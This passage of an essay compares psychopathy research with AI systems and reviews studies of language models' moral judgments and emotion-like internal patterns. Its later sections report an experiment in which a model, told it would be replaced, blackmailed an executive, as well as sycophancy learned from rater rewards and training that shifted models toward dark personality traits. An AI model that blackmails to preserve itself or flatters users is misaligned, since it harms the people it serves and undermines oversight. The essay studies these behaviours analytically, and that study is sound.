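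Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Sackris describes two meta-analyses, published in 2019 and 2022, that shared 16 of their source publications. In the earlier one, Timm Poeppl and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people have reduced activity in the amygdala, as Blair's theory would predict. In the later one, Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs found no such reduction. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024), Deming, Koenigs and some of the reviewers of empathy research found mostly null relationships between psychopathy and the middle of the frontal lobes. Philosophers can therefore cite studies both for and against the claim that psychopathic brains lack what moral feeling requires.

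### Guilt

Guilt is a better candidate than empathy for the emotion that moral judgment requires, because it is a response to one's own wrongdoing. But guilt is hard to measure. A prisoner may feign it to get parole, or feel it and hide it from other prisoners. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying the guilt people expect to feel in situations where they have something to lose by acting on it.

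Gong, Brazil and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, used a trust game in which one player invests money, the researchers multiply it by four, and a second player decides how much to give back. If the first player invests 10 coins, the second has 40. Before deciding, the second player guesses how much the first expects to get back. On average, participants guessed that the first player expected 44% of the total, or about 18 of the 40 coins, and they returned 36%, or about 14. They also said how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. From their choices, the researchers estimated how much each person was willing to pay to avoid guilt.

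All 63 participants played as the second player. None was an offender, and 50 were women. Their scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory had no reliable relation to how much they thought the other player expected, but those with higher scores anticipated less guilt (a correlation of −0.33) and seemed less willing to pay to avoid it (−0.28). This is close to how people would respond if they knew what others expected of them but did not care. The confidence intervals are wide, though. The one for anticipated guilt runs from −0.53 to −0.10, so the true relation could be strong or very weak.

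Participants also filled in a second questionnaire, which its designers modelled on the PCL-R. Its total score had almost no relation to anticipated guilt (−0.09) or to how much money people returned (0.00). Gong and colleagues had expected the Inventory to work better outside prisons, but the scale with more in common with the PCL-R still did not show the effect. Another limitation is that the game measures guilt about disappointing someone who took a financial risk, and a person might feel little guilt about that but a great deal about hurting a child.

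In *Anticipation of Guilt for Everyday Moral Transgressions* (2016), Ana Seara-Cardoso and colleagues scanned the brains of volunteers from the general public while they thought about how guilty they would feel about various minor wrongs. Activity in the anterior insula, a region that helps people register their own bodily feelings, generally varied with how much guilt they expected. This link was weaker in people with more of the interpersonal traits of psychopathy, such as manipulation. The researchers found no similar pattern in a second group, who judged how wrong the acts were, so the difference seemed to concern guilt and not moral judgment.

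These results support the view that psychopathic traits affect guilt more than knowledge of right and wrong. But a weaker link between brain activity and expected guilt does not mean that people felt less guilt, since they might produce the same feeling, or the same answer, in another way. The link to interpersonal traits is also odd, because if psychopathy were a lack of emotion, the affective traits should matter most. Neither study tested psychopathic offenders. The evidence about guilt, which matters most to the philosophical argument, is therefore much thinner than the evidence about empathy.

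### A deficit of degree

Larsen, who led the 2025 review, had earlier suggested that psychopathic people have all the usual emotions, but more weakly. He compares them to people with poor eyesight, who see the same kinds of things as others but less sharply, whereas Cleckley's colour-blind patient lacks one kind of experience completely. One of his arguments is that people who lose all their emotions after brain damage also lose the motivation to do anything. Since psychopathic people have desires and act on them, he concludes that their emotions cannot be missing.

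This argument shows only that people with psychopathy have some emotion. A man can be greedy, proud and quick to anger, and have plenty of motivation, without ever feeling guilt. To show that nobody with psychopathy lacks moral emotions, Larsen needs evidence about those emotions specifically. Some of the evidence on empathy qualifies, because concern for others is close to compassion. The modest differences that Campos and colleagues found fit a partial deficit much better than a complete absence.

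Larsen explains that, on Prinz's theory, weak disapproval is still disapproval, so a psychopathic person should judge bullying wrong, but perhaps less wrong than other people do. Larsen suggests looking for this difference in opinions about which wrongs the law should forbid. For example, most people would think it wrong to put blue ink in someone's shampoo but would not make it a crime. Someone with weaker emotions might think the same of more serious acts.

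The hypothesis that psychopathic people's emotions are uniformly weak is hard to test because it predicts ordinary answers to most questions. People with uniformly weak emotions would still rank murder, theft and pranks in the usual order, and they might use words like "very wrong" for whatever they disapproved of most. Numerical ratings might not reveal the difference either, since two people can both rate an act 9 out of 10 while feeling quite differently about it. The hypothesis is also most useful to sentimentalists when it makes the fewest predictions.

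Psychopathy has an average correlation of about −0.31 with self-reported empathy. Suppose that people with more empathy gave more typical moral judgments, with a correlation of 0.45, and that psychopathy affected judgment only through empathy. We would then expect a correlation of about 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgments, which is what Marshall and colleagues found. The match proves little, because the 0.45 is invented and the averages of −0.31 and 0.14 come from different studies. But it shows that a small difference in judgment is compatible with sentimentalism if the difference in emotion is also small.

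The 2025 review also raises a problem for this proposal. If Larsen and colleagues are right that people with high PCL scores have ordinary empathy, there may be no empathy deficit for it to explain. Larsen had already said that his account applied only to people whose emotions really were weak, and that the PCL-R did not reliably identify them.

### Mixed groups and the case against the diagnosis

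Because a high PCL-R total does not require much callousness, a group of psychopathic offenders may include people with very different emotions. Suppose that ten of the 20 men in such a group are 0.8 standard deviations below average in empathy and the other ten are average. The group's mean is then only 0.4 standard deviations below average. Researchers comparing the group with 20 other prisoners would have less than a 25% chance of detecting the difference. If all 20 men in the psychopathic group had the deficit, the chance would be about 70%.

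Mixed groups may therefore explain some of the null results, but not all of them. If the affective items pick out the callous men, analysing those items separately should reduce this problem. But in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy*, the affective facet had a correlation of −0.01 with performance on the eyes test. Defenders of the usual view can reply that the eyes test measures cognitive empathy, which was never supposed to be the main problem. That reply is reasonable as long as they don't also count poor scores on such tests as evidence for the deficit.

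It is hard to tell whether psychopathic people lack empathy, partly because the word has so many definitions. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (January 2026) cites an earlier review that identified 43 of them. Depending on the definition chosen, almost any result can seem to confirm or refute the claim that psychopathic people lack empathy.

Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths, two of the reviewers of empathy research, had already warned in *Philosophers on Psychopaths* (2017) that philosophers cite this literature selectively. According to Sackris, they thought philosophers had been especially drawn to Blair's work, without good reason. The warning is fair, but it also applies to sceptics. Citing only the 2025 review would give a misleading picture, and so would citing only Burghart and Mier.

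Larsen goes further and doubts whether psychopathy is a real condition at all. He asks at what point weak emotion becomes a disorder if emotional strength varies continuously. In his book *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that the diagnosis lacks scientific support and does harm in the criminal justice system. The 2025 review makes part of the same case, citing evidence that PCL scores are at best moderately related to later offending and that people with high scores benefit from rehabilitation about as much as others do.

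Defenders can accept that psychopathy has no sharp boundary. Blood pressure also varies continuously, and doctors still find it useful to diagnose high blood pressure. Many researchers now treat psychopathy as several traits that vary in strength, and Song and colleagues cite evidence linking it to a greater risk of aggression in and out of prison. Defenders can also argue that a rater who has read twenty years of a man's case files knows more about his callousness than a psychologist who shows him photographs for an hour.

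These are good reasons to keep studying the traits, and perhaps to keep using the checklist to assess risk, but weaker reasons to believe that the emotions are missing. A score can help predict violence, whatever the person feels, because it includes past violence. Case files record what a man did and said, but he may have felt guilty while robbing someone, or felt nothing and behaved well out of caution.

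Philosophers who want to use psychopathy as a test need people whose guilt and concern can be shown to be very weak. Larsen advises finding a reliable way to identify such people before studying their moral judgments. That would mean choosing participants by several measures of emotion, including responses they cannot easily fake, instead of by their total PCL-R score. Some people with high scores would probably not qualify, and some participants who did qualify might never have been to prison.

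## The comparison of AI systems with psychopaths

A prisoner with a high PCL-R score may still feel some guilt. Most people assume that a computer feels none, so an AI system that gives sensible answers about right and wrong can look like a purer case of moral knowledge without moral emotion. Journalists and some academics instead compare AI systems with psychopaths to explain why the systems might be dangerous. They argue that AI systems, much like psychopaths, produce correct moral statements and pursue goals efficiently but have no moral emotions. Because psychopaths do a lot of harm, these writers conclude that we should expect similar harm from AI.

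The press has compared AI systems with psychopaths since at least 2018, when the BBC presented "Norman" as "the world's first psychopath AI". Norman was an image-captioning model that researchers at MIT had trained on captions from an online forum about death. Writers have meant different things by the comparison. Mind Matters' *All AI’s Are Psychopaths* (2020) complained that AI systems do not understand the effects of what they do. It cited tests in which deep-learning programs answered about 90% of questions about what objects looked like but only 10% of questions about cause and effect. A person with that weakness would be bad at scheming. Most later writers worry instead that AI systems predict the effects of their actions very well but have no feelings to restrain them.

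### Nerantzi's amoral calculator

Nerantzi (2025), a legal scholar, makes the most careful version of the comparison in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*. In her account, psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions and are both instrumentally rational, meaning that they can find effective ways to reach their goals. She calls them "amoral calculators". Her opening example is Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". The description would fit a language model even better, since its only source of information about emotions is text.

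Many psychopathic offenders act on impulse and plan badly, so Nerantzi limits the comparison to "subclinical" or "successful" psychopaths, who have very high Factor 1 scores but only slightly raised Factor 2 scores. They are callous and manipulative but lead fairly normal lives and often do well in white-collar jobs. She likens them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economic theory.

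She has in mind the AI agents that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe in their standard textbook. The designers set a goal, and the agent takes whatever action it expects to serve that goal best. If the goal is to win at chess, the agent will blackmail its opponent if that would help. If the goal is profit, it will manipulate the market.

Nerantzi concedes that AI systems are not human and that there is too little evidence to say they are conscious or can feel pain. She also accepts that they select actions but, unlike people, do not choose or reconsider their goals, and that they lack moral emotions for different reasons than psychopaths do. She still thinks the comparison is worth making because her main question is what moral and criminal responsibility require.

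The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues in The Conversation that real empathy requires feeling what another person's emotion is like, which AI systems cannot do. But they can recognise emotions from faces, voices and words, and respond as if they cared, perhaps to calm an angry driver or sell a product. In this, she says, they resemble "what common sense calls a psychopath", who reads other people and fakes sympathy to manipulate them. She is right to attribute this picture to common sense, because people with psychopathic traits do slightly worse than others on tests of reading minds. An important difference, she notes, is that an AI system's purposes come from its designers.

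### Blunted feelings and no feelings

On the usual account, a psychopathic person has the same emotional systems as everyone else, but some of them respond weakly. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that a language model differs because it has no such systems.

This difference affects how much harm we should expect. A man without compassion still has feelings such as greed, boredom, pride and anger. These give him reasons to hurt people, and without the moral emotions he has less to restrain him. If a system has no feelings, it lacks the compassion that might stop it from robbing someone, but it also lacks the greed and boredom that might make it want to.

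Nerantzi tries to narrow the gap between psychopaths and AI systems by citing a 2016 study in which people with psychopathic traits tolerated more pain than others, and those with higher tolerance were also more indifferent to other people's pain. She suggests that psychopaths' emotional deficits may be partly a deficit of sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. But people who tolerate more pain than most still feel it.

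It is also less clear than it once was that language models have nothing like emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found patterns of activity inside the model that represent emotion concepts and influence its behaviour. They use the term "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

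In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even this goes too far. When a person is afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and get ready to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross see no such changes in the model, and suggest that the researchers have found its representation of what emotion words mean.

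Neither side has evidence of guilt or compassion in the model, so Nerantzi's claim that AI systems lack moral emotions has not been refuted. But one of the experiments fits the comparison with psychopaths badly. In a simulated company, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", and fell to zero when they did the reverse. Psychopathic offenders worry people because they stay calm when others would not, so someone who relied on the comparison would probably have predicted the opposite, that calm would make blackmail more likely. However, this was one scenario and one model, and the researchers were adjusting its internal activity artificially.

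### Whose interests the system serves

Psychopathic people act for themselves. A swindler, for example, courts a widow because he wants her money. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculating their own interest, but this is hard to reconcile with her concession that AI agents pursue goals that someone else has given them. A debt-collection program that frightens pensioners serves the lender, so if anyone in this case is callous, it may be the lender.

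A language model's goals are harder to identify. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. They then adjust it, often by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, and users add their own instructions. This process doesn't require the finished model to have a goal and calculate the best means of achieving it. Training favours whatever scores well, but the model may not be trying to score well. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left descendants, but few people think about descendants when they choose what to eat.

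Ordinary chatbots therefore fit Nerantzi's description poorly. Fabes and colleagues give the example of an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a continuing relationship with its user, that sends a good-morning message. A separate scheduling program has prompted the model to write the greeting, though it can look as though the companion has been thinking about the user overnight. No interest in the relationship persists between messages.

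The comparison fits better when developers use a language model as an agent, with a task, some tools and permission to take many steps without asking. If a company tells such an agent to maximise a shop's profits and leaves it alone for a month, the agent may be quite close to Nerantzi's profit-maximiser, especially if the developers trained the model by rewarding success at similar tasks. So the same model can be more or less like her amoral calculator depending on its task.

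Even in these cases, missing emotion may not be what makes the agent dangerous. The chess agent blackmails its opponent because its only goal is to win. If the designers had included the opponent's welfare in that goal, the agent would leave the opponent alone, even though it would still feel nothing. A sentimentalist can reply that humans come to include other people's welfare in their goals through moral emotions, and that designers may find no good substitute. That worry is reasonable, but it is mainly about how hard it is to specify a goal, which research on psychopaths does little to address.

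Chatbots' well-known tendency to flatter users also doesn't look much like selfishness. Fabes and colleagues cite a 2024 study of five AI assistants, all of which tended to tell users what they already believed. The researchers traced this partly to the training, because human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to an accurate one. The assistants flattered users because flattery had earned good ratings, whereas a psychopath flatters to get something from his victim.

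### Moral language learned from text

On Blair's theory, children come to see hitting as bad because they find other children's distress unpleasant. A language model has no such experience and learns moral language from what people have written, much as a woman blind from birth learns from other people that ripe tomatoes are red. Abbott said he had learned about emotions in the same way. This is probably the closest similarity between language models and psychopaths, if psychopaths do lack the feelings.

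But a psychopathic child learns the rules while already wanting things they forbid, and may mostly learn what he can get away with. Before training, a language model has no wants that the rules could frustrate. Its training text also includes a vast amount of writing by people who felt guilt and pity and explained why. The text includes plenty of cruelty and fraud too, so learning from it does not guarantee good behaviour.

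The later stage of training has a more worrying parallel in Blair's work. In Blair's view, a parent's smack mainly teaches a child to be wary of the parent. A rater's score is more like a smack than like a victim's distress, because it depends on what the rater notices. A model might therefore learn what satisfies raters instead of what avoids harm, and the flattery suggests that this sometimes happens. The comparison does point to a real danger here, but the danger would exist for any learner whose teacher gives imperfect rewards, whether or not the learner has feelings.

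### One personality or many characters

Psychopathy is supposed to be a lasting personality, but a language model can write as a gentle nurse in one conversation and as a torturer in the next. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research on Claude, training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. But a company can change that character with a page of instructions. Fabes and colleagues describe how instructions can stop an AI companion from naming the user's feelings or offering comfort. Users then find it cold, although the underlying model is the same.

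An actor can also play both a nurse and a torturer, but we assume that he has a character of his own offstage. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, doubts that current language models have an equivalent. On Zare's account, character requires a body, or something like one, that the system must keep in order, so that events can go well or badly for the system. It also requires a history that builds up over time and a self-model that ties this history to lasting values. If Zare is right, a language model without these has neither a good character nor a psychopathic one.

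*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins et al., 2026) shows how easily a model's character can change. The "Dark Triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards cynical manipulation). The researchers gave language models a little extra training on items from questionnaires that measure these traits. As few as 36 items shifted the models' answers on other tests, including moral dilemmas, towards those of people with dark traits in the researchers' sample of 318 volunteers.

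This result counts against the view that language models are psychopathic simply because they feel nothing. The extra training changed how the models behaved but presumably did not remove any feelings, so a lack of feeling cannot explain the change. The result is still not reassuring, because if 36 questionnaire items can have this much effect, a model's usual good behavior may be easy to remove.

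### A comparison with a disputed condition

Any comparison of AI systems with psychopaths depends on what psychopaths are like, which is disputed. Nerantzi relies heavily on Blair. She writes that psychopaths treat all wrongs as breaches of convention, and mentions some who said that hitting a child was wrong because it is "not socially acceptable". But Blair's psychopathic patients made the opposite mistake in their yes-or-no answers, treating breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and total psychopathy scores did not predict performance in the later forced-choice study.

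Blair's patients were also men in secure hospitals, whereas Nerantzi wants to compare AI with people who have successful careers. She could reply that both groups have high scores on Factor 1, which includes callousness. But that reply works only if high scores reliably indicate missing emotion, and the evidence from offenders is mixed. Popular versions of the argument make stronger claims. Briefly's *Are AIs Really Psychopaths?*, which quotes from a Psychology Today article on Nerantzi's argument, includes the claim that nothing ever feels morally wrong to a psychopath, which nobody has shown.

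If psychopathic people make real moral judgments without moral emotions, then a lack of emotion is no reason to deny that language models make moral judgments. There might be other reasons to deny it, for example that language models have no beliefs. The comparison with psychopaths could still serve as a warning that an agent may judge correctly and act badly.

If psychopathic people do have moral emotions, only weaker ones, then the AI system would be the only party to the comparison without them. Studies linking psychopathy to violence would be studies of people with somewhat less concern than average, and we could not safely apply their findings to something with no concern at all. That would leave only the imaginary amoral calculator as a comparison. Philosophers and economists can learn from imaginary agents, but real psychopaths were meant to be the evidence that such agents exist and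 do harm.

On responsibility, Nerantzi mainly asks for consistency. Most legal scholars deny that AI systems can be criminally responsible, partly because the systems lack moral emotions. If that is a good reason, she argues, it should also count in favour of excusing psychopaths, whom courts now hold responsible. If courts are right about psychopaths, a lack of moral emotions cannot be enough to rule out responsibility for AI. This is correct, but she recognises that it does not settle whether AI systems can be responsible. They may also lack consciousness and the capacity to suffer, which many people think punishment requires. Someone can therefore consistently hold that a psychopath is responsible for fraud and that a trading program is not.

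### Warning or slur

Some writers think the comparison is a needed warning. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, holds that only a being with a central nervous system can really understand why murder is wrong, because only it can feel pain and loss. On this view, other beings can at best simulate empathy, as psychopaths do, and may stop as soon as the simulation is no longer useful. Stewart quotes another paper's description of a language model as "inherently sociopathic". But Stewart assumes that moral understanding requires feeling, which philosophers hoped to test by studying psychopaths. Stewart also says that artificial beings will always be "one processing cycle away from potentially becoming psychopathic", which implies that a lack of feeling is not enough to make them psychopathic.

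*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, by Crable, describes a more practical proposal from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Damasio would give machines something like health, a set of internal variables to keep in balance, and have them act as if harm to other people were harm to themselves. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tried a version of this with simple simulated agents that each learned to maintain their own internal state. In some simulations, an agent could observe its partner's state, which the researchers compare to cognitive empathy. In others, the partner's distress directly affected the agent's own state, as in affective empathy. The agents helped each other only when their states were linked in this second way.

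This result supports the idea that knowing about suffering does not by itself lead to helping. But it depends heavily on the design. Each agent's only task was to maintain its own well-being, so an unlinked agent had little reason to help. Developers can reward a language model for being helpful without giving it any well-being to protect. Damasio's proposal could even backfire. If a machine had its own health to protect and its link to other people failed, it would have the self-interest that makes psychopaths dangerous, which today's language models may not have.

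The comparison may be more useful to researchers, because psychologists already have tests for callousness and manipulation, and researchers might use them to detect early that a model is changing for the worse. Crable reports that Lulla found it disturbingly easy to get chatbots to adopt dark traits. Strongly prosocial prompts had much less effect and left the chatbots "kind of neutral". This asymmetry would be important if it holds up, but companies had already trained these chatbots to be considerate, so there may have been little room for improvement.

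Critics can reply that the word "psychopath" makes people look for the wrong signs. Someone who expects a cold schemer may not worry about a warm, agreeable chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. That person may also conclude that a model that sounds caring is safe, or that making a model sound more caring would make it safer.

The label may also be unfair to people with the diagnosis. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* asks, half in jest, why we should not lump together the things that scare us, and suggests that we no longer need psychopaths as a focus for our fears. One reason not to is that psychopathy is a diagnosis given to real people, and it can affect how courts and parole boards treat them. Larsen thinks it does harm in the justice system. Headlines that apply it to a machine with no inner life spread the belief that these people feel nothing, which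 is one of the least well-supported claims about them.

Nerantzi knows that the comparison can look like clickbait and wants people to use it more thoughtfully. But an engineer could give the same warning without mentioning psychopathy, by saying that a system can work out what will frighten a customer into paying and that nothing in its goal counts against frightening the customer.

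## Moral knowledge and conduct in language models

According to the usual description, a psychopath can say which acts are wrong, feels nothing about them and does them anyway. Researchers have tested language models on each part of this description, but seldom on more than one at a time. They began with moral knowledge. A psychologist who had already tested psychopathic prisoners led one of the early studies.

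### GPT-4 and the moral–conventional scenarios

Eyal Aharoni, who had given 109 prisoners the forced-choice version of the moral–conventional task, also tested a language model on scenarios from that research. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, broke a moral rule, and the other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, broke only a convention. Philosophy undergraduates answered the same question, and the researchers kept the best student answer for each act. They then showed 286 American adults the ten pairs of answers without mentioning that a computer had written half of them.

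A machine passes the original Moral Turing Test if people cannot tell its moral remarks from a human's. It passes a comparative version if people rate its remarks at least as highly. GPT-4 passed the comparative version, since participants rated its answers as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students'. Its overall advantage was a modest 1.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and its answers were about a quarter longer, which may have raised its ratings. GPT-4 failed the original version, because once participants knew that a computer had written one answer in each pair, they typically identified the computer's answer seven times in ten.

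Aharoni and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They write that it could make the usual distinction between morals and conventions, but so can criminal psychopaths. They also compare it to the psychopaths who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it scored highly for rationality and intelligence but not for emotion or compassion.

The point about compassion is weaker than it sounds, because participants rated GPT-4's answers as neither more nor less compassionate than the students'. GPT-4 also said that the robbery violated the passer-by's right to safety, whereas Blair's psychopathic patients were less likely than other patients to mention the victim in their reasons. GPT-4 did not have to say whether robbery would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it, so the experiment did not repeat the part of Blair's task that his patients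 found hardest.

Other models also treat conventions as minor. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' ratings of short moral stories with the average human ratings. Most models scored breaches of social norms at about zero, though Grok and Meta's models rated them at least as severely as people do. On average, the models rated harm and unfairness more severely than people do, whereas people with higher psychopathy scores give harm and fairness less weight than the average person does.

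### One mechanism for theft and rudeness

Sackris argued that if the distinction between moral and conventional offences were deep, people's brains should process the two differently. Researchers can examine this idea more directly in a language model than in a person, because they can remove parts of the model and see which answers change.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this with 14 fairly small models. They first used 73 pairs of moral phrases to look for the attention heads that made a model label an act "wrong" and not "justified". Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. The phrases in each new pair differed by up to three words or parts of words. Five annotators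 who did not know the study's purpose had classified each difference as a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, or as unrelated to anyone's conduct.

In every model, the heads that mattered for judging theft mattered about as much for judging rude remarks and risky shortcuts. In a separate set of 400 scenarios, removing these heads also reduced the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable acts by more than a third. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. The models therefore seem to use the same mechanism for moral judgments as for other judgments of conduct.

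Yet the models could tell the five standards apart. When the researchers asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model favoured the annotators' answer at least 81% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is a problem for Sackris's argument, because it shows that a system can distinguish morality from manners without separate machinery for judging them. Finding shared brain areas would therefore not show that people cannot distinguish the two.

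Language models also link moral ideas to each other internally. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that models' representations of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, overlapped more than their representations of comparable non-moral concepts. But researchers can easily mistake a response to moral words for a response to moral content. Liga and colleagues found that most of the internal features that had seemed to mark moral content mainly detected words such as "morally" in the prompt.

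### Telling competence from imitation

A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people condemn, probably including Blair's stories and the commentary on them, whereas a prisoner who wants to sound reformed has to work out what people condemn. When the model answers correctly, it may therefore be reproducing its training text, a difficulty that Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem" in a 2026 article in *Nature*.

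Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. To explain the difference, Joshua May, a co-author, says in UAB Reporter (2026) that it usually matters whether a lie to one's spouse is meant to protect a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers can change morally relevant and irrelevant details in a story and see which ones affect the model's answer. They also need unfamiliar stories, such as one of the team's own involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, which few people can have discussed online.

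This definition of competence does not require feeling, so a system without emotions could in principle meet it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that some people would reserve the term for agents capable of motivation and concern for others. Current models do not meet that standard, however well they reason. This is the same dispute as the one between externalists and internalists, and better tests of reasoning will not resolve it.

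May doubts that any current model is competent even in the less demanding sense, partly because irrelevant changes can alter a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected the verdicts. We would doubt that a prisoner had a view of an assault if his answer depended on how the psychologist had numbered the page. Oh and Demberg tested older models, though, and the problem may be smaller now.

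Older models also predicted people's moral judgments imprecisely. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two such models with 940 people. The models' predictions of how people would rate 60 situations correlated highly with the actual ratings, but differed clearly from them for 52 of the situations. So the models could roughly predict which acts people consider worse, but not how bad people consider them.

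Most research on the moral abilities of language models could not have detected imitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 such papers in *Beyond Verdicts*. All but one required verdicts, and 52 marked the answers against a reference standard, such as the opinions of volunteers or experts. Fewer than half required the models to justify their verdicts. Only one gave a model raw information and left it to identify what was morally important. In the other papers, the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts, as Blair did in his one-sentence stories.

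Models can even reproduce the connection between feeling and moral judgment. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports tests of GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless but taboo acts, like those Haidt used with people. The models' judgments were similar to people's, though slightly more lenient. Their judgments of how wrong an act was depended on how much it would bother someone, not on how much harm it did. Psychologists often take this pattern in people as a sign that emotion drives the judgment. But the models could have learned it from text written by people whose emotions drove their judgments, so the pattern alone does not show that whatever produces it has emotions.

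Language models know a great deal about what people condemn, but it is harder to tell whether they have moral views of their own. When a person disagrees with others, that is some evidence that the person's views are their own. Language models also disagree with the average person about how much harm and loyalty matter, but their unusual opinions may come from the text their developers chose for training or from the people who rated their answers.

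### Emotion-like patterns inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back in and recorded which pattern of internal activity went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in situations that did not name the emotion. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller for back pain, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous, although only the number had changed.

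The researchers also strengthened patterns artificially. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, over thousands of pairs. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity made the model more likely to choose it, on average by enough to raise an even chance to about three in four. Strengthening "hostile" made the model less likely to choose an activity.

Reading an emotion from a model's activity is weak evidence that the model has anything like that emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also identified unnamed emotions in writing, using only word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near each other. Texts about desperation often contain words for losses, such as the loss of a job or a wife, so those words can indicate that a person is probably desperate. Fixed word associations explain the painkiller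 result less well, and they do not explain why strengthening a pattern changes the model's choices.

Zare has a reply to the experiments that strengthened patterns. A model uses its concepts to predict text, so changing a concept will change the text. Similarly, a novelist who thinks hard about jealousy will write a different scene, but need not be jealous. Zare would be more impressed by internal states that tracked what had happened to the system itself. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find a lasting emotional state of this kind. The patterns mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation, though, so it may keep track of emotions in another way.

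The debate about psychopathy concerns moral emotions in particular, and the evidence for these in the model is suggestive but slight. The closest thing to compassion is a "loving" pattern, which grew stronger just before the model replied, in every conversation the researchers compared. The closest thing to indignation is an "angry" pattern, which was active while the model worked out that it would be harmful to help someone keep young, poorer users engaged on a service where they were already spending heavily. There is also a "guilty" pattern, but the researchers' example is a user who had forgotten a parent's birthday. To find something like guilt in the model, they would have to show that the pattern appears after the model itself has done wrong and affects what it does next.

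Even then, the model might feel nothing. A functional emotion could have all the effects of guilt, such as making a repeat offence less likely and prompting an apology, without being felt.

A language model might show that moral judgment does not require moral emotion, but this depends on which kind of emotion a theory requires. Blair's theory requires only a mechanism that makes harmful acts aversive. A functional emotion might be such a mechanism, in which case a model that had one would not be a counterexample. Prinz describes moral belief as a disposition to feel disapproval. If that requires real feeling, a model with functional emotions but no feelings could refute his theory, provided that its moral judgments were genuine.

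Most experts think that language models feel nothing, though nobody can yet prove it. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey, conducted before modern chatbots, in which 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI systems are conscious, while 3% accepted it or leaned towards it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034. Someone who shares this scepticism can accept that today's models have no felt moral emotions. The difficulty in using these models against Prinz is then showing that they make moral judgments at all.

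### What models do as agents

Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on that understanding. They write that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour, and that one does not predict the other. This sounds much like the slogan that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

Early research on "moral hypocrisy" in language models compared two kinds of statement. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, compared the values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract with their judgments of particular cases. The models were often inconsistent, according to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), but the study did not test their conduct, which would have required giving them something to do.

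In the blackmail experiment, the model acted as an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from the emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked helping someone defraud old people of their savings far below ordinary work. If we take both results at face value, the model rejects serious wrongdoing when asked about it but sometimes commits it under pressure.

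But the two results come from different versions of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues explain that the blackmail rate comes from an early version that Anthropic did not release, and that the released version rarely blackmails anyone. Even the early version refrained nearly four times in five. Since the company was fictional and the model was playing an assistant called Alex, it may have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step.

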